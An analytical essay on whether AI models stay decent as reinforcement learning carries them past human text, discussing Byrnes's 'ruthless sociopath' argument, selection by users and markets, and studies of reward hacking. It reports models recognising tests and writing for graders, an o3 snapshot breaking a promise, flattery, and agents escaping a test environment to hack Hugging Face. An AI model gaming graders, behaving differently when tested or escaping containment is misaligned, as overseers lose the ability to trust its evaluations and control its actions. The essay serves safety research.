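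Their own method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from its detected hacks but confines that learning to a separate set of weights, which the researchers then delete. This also prevented hacks that the monitor had missed, presumably because similar habits had collected in the same weights. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. Still, the remedy has no human equivalent, since nobody can confine a child's bad habits to one part of the brain and then remove that part.

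### Rewarding concern for people

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations to test traits such as honesty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare under pressure. They mixed a small amount of this material into the usual training of an OpenAI model, and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training but none of this material.

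The model with the added material did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour on other subjects, and training without any health or science conversations improved answers about health. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character had less effect on it than on the comparison model, but it still responded normally to instructions to be helpful.

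Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, and found that the earlier training protected it from becoming worse in general. This result is harder to interpret because the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so some of the protection might come from ordinary training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on a smaller open model. The effect was much weaker on two other models, which they attribute to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

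These experiments show that reward can push a model towards considerate behaviour in settings it hasn't practised. They don't show that the model has come to care about people, because a model that only sought reward would also learn that graders reward consideration, and would act considerately on most benchmarks because they are graded too. The false documents could help distinguish the two by teaching a model that its grader no longer rewards concern for human welfare, though users still value it. If the model stayed considerate, its concern would look much less like an attempt to earn reward.

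### Passing the test

Before releasing a model, developers test it and retrain or discard it if it does badly. A model can pass because its motives are good or because it recognises the test and behaves well during it. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models. The test passes all the good ones, catches 90% of the bad ones that don't recognise it, and catches none of the bad ones that do.

| Candidates | Before the test | Expected to remain |
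|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 90 |
| Bad, don't recognise the test | 9 | 0.9 |
| Bad, recognise the test | 1 | 1 |

The test is well worth having because it cuts the share of bad models from 10% to about 2%. But more than half of the remaining bad models can recognise tests, compared with a tenth at the start. Repeating the same kind of test would further raise the proportion that can.

Companies can't afford to train 100 large models and pick the best, so they usually retrain the one they have. Retraining might improve the model's motives, or it might only teach the model what the company checks for. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalized significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

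On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 snapshots reasoned explicitly about their graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and chose final actions to suit the grader in 39 to 42%. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal a model's awareness of its grader. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of such awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Some models also recognized the reward-seeking tests as tests. One treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership, and another wrote that it should choose the users because graders would reward that.

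The figures show only that a good result proves little by itself. Recognising a test isn't a sign of bad character, since an honest shop assistant may spot a mystery shopper and still serve her as he would anyone else. So developers can't simply reject every model that suspects a test, and if they penalised models for mentioning their suspicions, they would favour models that suspect a test but don't mention it.

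### What customers reward

After release, an AI system's survival depends on its users. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes this with an evolutionary model in which users' rewards determine which copies of an AI survive. An agent chooses between two actions, and the outcome depends on how often users reward each one.

For illustration, call the actions frankness and flattery. Each generation, all users want the same thing, frankness with probability *p* and flattery otherwise, and only copies that gave it to them leave successors. If each copy is frank with probability *f*, the long-run growth rate of the lineage is, apart from a constant,

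*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = *p*. If users want frankness 70% of the time, the most successful lineage is frank 70% of the time and flatters the other 30%. A lineage that is always frank dies out the first time users want flattery. So selection by customers can produce an agent that mixes good and bad conduct in proportion to how often customers want each.

The result depends on every copy facing the same demand at once. If each copy meets a different user with independent tastes, the surviving share in a large population is *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). When *p* is above ½, this share is highest if the copies are always frank. Real demand is probably between these two cases. *Alignment by Socialization* also assumes that users' tastes are fixed, but people who spend hours a day with a flattering chatbot might come to expect flattery.

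### Wild animals and domestic ones

Buyers also choose between AI systems, and some writers think competition between buyers will make AI selfish. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made this argument in 2023. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2024), a set of teaching slides, gives it in three steps: natural selection produces selfish behaviour, it may become a dominant force in AI development, and so future AI agents will tend to be selfish. By "selfish" he means favouring themselves and their own kind. In a passage Boudry quotes, Hendrycks predicts that companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

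The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that this is a string of verbal arguments. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and he wanted to see one before accepting such an extreme conclusion. Even a very simple model makes it clearer what the dispute is about. If ruthless agents have a share *x* of the market, and buyers order *k* times as many successors to a ruthless agent as to a considerate one, then after *n* generations of products the odds of ruthlessness are

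*k*ⁿ × *x*/(1 − *x*)

If ruthless agents start with 10% of the market, a 10% advantage (*k* = 1.1) raises their share to 43% in 20 generations, while a 10% disadvantage (*k* = 0.9) lowers it to 1.3%. Equally fierce competition can therefore select for or against ruthless agents, depending on whether buyers gain or lose by choosing them.

Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich, another philosopher, think buyers lose. They accept that AI systems meet the minimum conditions for natural selection, since models vary, later versions inherit much from earlier ones, and the market discards the failures. But dogs also meet these conditions, and most are friendly because breeders decided which dogs had puppies and selected against aggression. Boudry considers an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by that standard today's AI is thoroughly domesticated. Companies decide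 which models to build, and when a chatbot encourages suicide or tells a journalist to leave his wife, they hurry to fix it.

Boudry doesn't think commercial competition changes this. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the settlements after the Lockerbie bombing. He argues that even hostile governments would not want an AI that pursues its own desires and ignores their orders.

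The airline example works because the passengers are also the people who die in a crash. The harm done by an AI often falls on someone other than the customer. A firm that buys a ruthless negotiating agent gets the profit, while the people the agent deceives aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Boudry himself notes that some dogs, such as pit bulls, are bred to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their owners. He also accepts that a government might want a robot that kills on command, so long as it doesn't turn on its makers. Domestication is therefore an argument that AI will be loyal to whoever controls its breeding, but whether it will be kind to anyone else depends on what that person wants.

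Breeding may also change animals only superficially. Boudry points out that dogs still bite now and then, and that cattle still fight for their lives after thousands of years of domestication, because breeders never fully removed their wild instincts. He sees no reason for an AI to have such instincts, since it has no wild ancestors. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by humans, who do have them, and it can portray characters who cling to life and power.

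Three biologists and AI scholars also objected that developers can select only for outward behaviour because they no longer understand what happens inside their systems. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that this was true of all breeding until recently, and that people bred good dogs without knowing anything about genes. The comparison is weakest for models that recognise tests, because dogs could not understand the breeding programme.

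Boudry also argues that a language model can only appear to deceive, because a deceiver's genes gain something from deception in biology, whereas nothing about a released model's future depends on whether it fools its user. This is a fair point against Hendrycks, whose selfish AIs are supposed to be competing to survive, but the user has still been fooled. During training, an output that fools the grader does make similar outputs more common, and no survival instinct is needed to explain why the late o3 snapshot broke its promise.

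A commenter on Boudry's essay cited a recent case as evidence that the line between domestic and feral AI had already collapsed. Agents running on OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hu and colleagues cite the same incident as an example of reward hacking with real-world consequences. On their reading, the agents were trying to get a good score, as their training had taught them to do, and had not gone wild.

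Boudry does agree with Hendrycks that AI systems might well evolve a lust for dominance if they copied themselves freely and competed with no human choosing between them, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled jungle in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds them. Such robots would compete as human ancestors did, but might have none of the relatives, neighbours or long friendships that made kindness advantageous.

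### Kind, ruthless or eager to please

Pressure towards caring conduct is strongest when developers reward it directly and when the person harmed can complain to them. Developers lose business if a chatbot hurts its own user, but they may gain business if it hurts a stranger on the user's behalf. In that case the market favours the harmful conduct unless the law or public anger makes it expensive. Neither pressure has to produce a selfish system. A loyal agent with no wishes of its own may still act like a psychopath if someone asks it to frighten debtors.

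Graders and tests push AI systems towards reward-seeking, which resembles neither psychopathy nor ordinary human decency. A psychopath wants money or excitement and cares about other people's opinions mainly when he needs something from them. A reward-seeker may seek only approval, and will be scrupulously honest if its grader rewards honesty. In this respect it is closer to the ordinary people in Byrnes's theory, whose decency comes largely from wanting approval. But people seek approval from particular friends and heroes whom they can't easily replace, and they can feel ashamed when alone. The late o3 snapshot, by contrast, changed its conduct when a few thousand documents gave its grader different preferences.

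Psychopaths and reward-seekers also become dangerous in different circumstances. A psychopath would need the closest watching when he has something to gain. A reward-seeker with a sound grader may be safe even then, but a flawed grader may make it dangerous even during a trivial coding task. Højmark and colleagues add that when there is no grader, the approval a reward-seeker has been seeking is undefined, so its earlier good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do. It might then fall back on the characters it learned from human text, if later training has left enough of them intact.

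## Whether the influence of human text lasts as models go beyond it

Byrnes does not expect much of those characters to survive later training. In his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he grants that imitating people keeps today's chatbots from being ruthless, but he expects superintelligence to lose that protection one way or another.

### Two sources of competence

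Byrnes thinks an AI could run a company for years or invent a new science only by imitating skilled people or by consequentialism, his term for wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that lead to them.

He thinks such a search is ruthless by default because it turns harmless-sounding aims into dangerous ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes then argues that imitation can't go far beyond what people already know. Humanity has gone very far, inventing language, science and industry with the same brains it had in the Pleistocene and nobody to copy. A superintelligence would need the same ability, and he thinks only goal-directed search can supply it. Either language models will keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case superintelligence will come from another kind of AI that relies on search, or someone will change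 language models so that they rely on search too. Byrnes expects the first, but he predicts ruthless AI in both cases.

A commenter asked why there should be only two sources of competence. Byrnes answered that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. His answer is a reasonable guess about current research but weak evidence about future inventions. The two sources can also be combined. Another commenter pointed out that people pursue goals well enough to build civilisations, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agreed and credited the social drives that evolution gave them. The dispute is about whether motives learned from text could also keep a language model from becoming ruthless as it continues to learn.

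### The sealed box

Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether the models would have built new sciences and technologies, as people have since 30,000 BC.

The models would have to store what they discovered, perhaps by writing textbooks and keeping them in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Byrnes doubts this would work, and proposes a test that he says nobody has run. Researchers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts it would fail on hard new problems, because eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication. The model would have only a fixed number of layers of computation to work through such a chain of ideas before it produced the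 next token. A human student would need months to learn the subject, but her brain would change as she studied.

In the comments on Byrnes's follow-up post, *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), a critic replied that a model can feed its conclusions back to itself by writing them down, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations its own early layers can use. Byrnes thinks such notes would only add to the textbook. The critic partly agreed but doubted that automating AI research requires concepts as far from existing ones as linear algebra would be for that model.

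The alternative is to update the weights, and then something must decide which new ideas to learn. Suppose each result builds on the last and is right 99.9% of the time. A chain of 1,000 results then has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. A check that catches 99% of the errors raises that chance to 99%. Byrnes agrees that the box needs a check like this, and he thinks the check is how the models would become ruthless. Whatever decides that an idea works amounts to an objective, and with each century in the box, more of the models' behaviour would come from pursuing that objective and less from human text.

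A simple formula shows what he fears. If each round of learning replaces a fraction *d* of a model's dispositions, the share that still comes from human text after *n* rounds is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* at 1%, the share is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000.

### Keeping human motives while learning

The formula assumes that new learning overwrites old motives, but a physicist who learns quantum mechanics doesn't become less fond of her children. One commenter argued that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, and notice when success at a smaller goal conflicts with them. A model that starts with human-like motives might do the same. Byrnes replied that people keep beliefs separate from desires in a way that language models don't.

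The same commenter suggested mixing character training, which reinforces good conduct, into every round. If it makes up a share *s* of each round, the influence of the original character becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ

This levels off at *s* instead of falling to zero. If a tenth of the training is character training, a tenth of the influence remains, although that may not be enough to restrain the rest.

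Byrnes doubts that character training would keep working as models go beyond human text, because it depends on patterns in that text. Training a model to write that it will be honest helps only because people who write this usually go on to be honest. If they had always gone on to lie, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further the weights drift from pretraining, the less reason there is to trust these patterns. Developers could instead have an unchanging model judge the trained model's conduct, but Byrnes expects a powerful learner to find ways to fool it. He may be right, but nobody has shown that learning new mathematics would change what a model associates with honesty.

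Another reply is that a better imitator would also imitate how people discover things. People invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people should be able to invent similar things, and have human motives for doing so. Byrnes answers that language models can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not the process that changed him. A model trained on 1,000 diaries of people learning the subject would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to found a field of its own.

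One critic wants new algorithms that imitate people over long periods and learn as people learn. If these worked, an AI could go far beyond human text by imitation alone, so it would be false that an AI must either imitate people or go far beyond what they wrote. Byrnes's argument against this is a prediction about what engineers can build, and the linear-algebra experiment would test part of that prediction.

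Byrnes's later work is less pessimistic about mixed motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he asks whether an AI's desires about the future would eventually override its desire to be honest and follow norms. An AI that wanted everyone to feel bliss might obey society's norms while slowly changing them. But an AI that cared about honesty could also foresee this and object. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable, and depends on the balance between the motives. He was writing about an AI with built-in social drives, but a language model with decent values might protect them in the same way.

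Human-like motives could also change through reflection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes "value systematization", in which an agent comes to see its various values as special cases of a simpler one. For example, some people start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians. An AI that wants to be helpful, harmless and honest may likewise notice that these goals conflict and rank one above the others. Models used to lose such conclusions when a conversation ended, but a model that keeps memories can save them and, through shared memories, pass them to other copies.

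Byrnes calls the question of whether to prevent all such change the value drift dilemma. Locking in today's values rules out moral progress and may make the AI brittle in a changed world, but if developers don't lock them in, they can't predict what goals the AI will develop.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes attributes nearly all the abilities of today's models to pretraining, and cites three studies from 2025 that play down the role of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each study compares a trained model with its base model, the version before this training.

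Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, called pass@*k*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and found that most of it was sound, so the base models weren't just guessing.

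Training can raise a model's average chance of solving a problem in one attempt while lowering its average chance over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0.01%. Averaged over the two problems, the chance of success in one attempt rises from about 10% to 45%, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 51%.

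Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar gains without further training. Their method repeatedly rewrites part of a base model's answer, favouring versions to which the model assigns a high probability. In effect, it raises each answer's probability to a power, which makes likely answers even more likely. The results nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on some other tasks.

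Reinforcement learning favours answers that score well, which may not be the ones that were most likely at the start. If it only made likely answers even more likely, that would be good news about models' motives. For example, if a decent answer starts out 49 times as likely as a callous one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 5.8 million times as likely.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the improvements of trained models by steering their base models. They found directions in a base model's internal activity that produce behaviours such as checking a result or backtracking, and used the trained model to decide when to switch each one on. This recovered about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning while steering only about 5 to 12% of tokens. For models that had learned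 from a stronger model's worked reasoning, it recovered 11% of the improvement.

That second figure complicates Byrnes's two categories. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger one, which is imitation of a machine rather than a person. If each generation of models learns mostly from the last, the influence of human authors could fade even though every model still learns by imitation.

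Later studies are more divided. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that ordinary training mostly uses problems the model can already solve, which can't raise pass@256 much but can make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yet some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had never answered correctly, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

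Failing a problem 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve it. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Studies of models' internal activity also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning features that appeared only during reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training changed a model's outputs but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

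The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. The detailed experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and a commenter on Byrnes's essay warned that such findings may not stay relevant as companies do more reinforcement learning. The experiments support Byrnes's account of the models tested, but they can't show how much reinforcement learning contributes to the strongest models of late 2026.

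### Discoveries that nobody had made

Those models have found things that no person knew. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939 about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that this didn't change his views, because finding a counterexample is very different from finding a proof.

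In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, the agents took about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in a form that a computer could check.

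*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The straightforward method takes about *n*² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. The second assumption was that no method could lower the exponent below 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The new exponent is 2.9995.

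These discoveries show that models can do more than repeat what people have written. Byrnes claims that imitation can't take them *far* beyond it, which is harder to test. People had already posed these problems and built much of the theory around them. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed the approach that the AI used for Navier–Stokes. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) cites work on matrix multiplication from 1981 and 1982. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, says in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that it is a misconception that mathematicians just pick existing conjectures and try to prove them. The models in Byrnes's box would also have to come up with the conjectures themselves.

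Mathematics also has an unusually good check, since a program can verify a proof without any information about human values. Models could therefore learn a great deal from such checks while pursuing only a narrow objective. Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips, but he worries about objectives that an AI could advance by acting on the world, as it would when running a company.

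Research on reinforcement learning gives some support to his premise that today's models can't go far beyond what they have learned. In its review of earlier work, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) describes a study in which models trained with reinforcement learning could recombine skills they had already learned but remained weak on "transformative" tasks. In another study it describes, longer training uncovered ways of reasoning that the base model couldn't reach, so the weakness may be partly due to how long the models were trained.

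### Tracking the motives

Even a far more impressive discovery wouldn't refute the either-or. If a language model built a whole new science, Byrnes could say that someone had found a way to make it rely on search. He would then have to explain any decent conduct by the model, but we can't infer decency from a correct proof, because a kind mathematician and a ruthless one could both write it.

When a commenter asked what evidence would change his mind, Byrnes named three results that might confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning from random weights, without pretraining, and the model wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was unrecognisable in any language. He might be confused if models began to produce results that the base model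 had perhaps a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing, however cleverly researchers sampled from it. He adds that being confused wouldn't necessarily change his mind, because he might find another explanation.

The last of these suggests that researchers could measure how far a model has moved beyond its pretraining by estimating how unlikely the trained model's successful answers were under the base model. A chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ corresponds to about 332 bits, whereas in Byrnes's own example of a difficult proof, later training contributed only about 8 bits. Computing power is a poor measure, because a lot of it may change a model very little.

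Conduct could then be plotted against this distance. The o3 snapshots showed that researchers can follow a model's conduct through a training run, but all of them came from the same base model. To isolate the influence of human text, researchers could start with two models that differ only in what they read about AI, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, and give both the same reinforcement learning in growing amounts. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the rates at which the two models behave badly after an amount *t* of this training, the quantity to watch is

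gap(*t*) = |*B*₁(*t*) − *B*₂(*t*)|

The gap should shrink towards zero if later training dilutes the influence of the text, but level off or even grow if the early motives help determine what the models learn. Much of the gap in *Alignment Pretraining* remained after post-training, but that post-training didn't include this kind of reinforcement learning.

A gap near zero could mean that both models had become ruthless or that both had become decent, so researchers would need to report the rates as well. They would also have to test the models in situations that resemble the training tasks and where ruthlessness gives an advantage. Otherwise the gap might last only because the training never affected the behaviour they were measuring.

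Models that learn after release would need such tests repeatedly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent's job may train it in unwanted ways, much as people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. It also notes that developers can't easily recreate months of an agent's memories in a test before release. It describes a protocol in which a model gets a little character training each day before returning to work. Developers could measure the model's conduct just before each session, before the training could mask any drift from the previous day.
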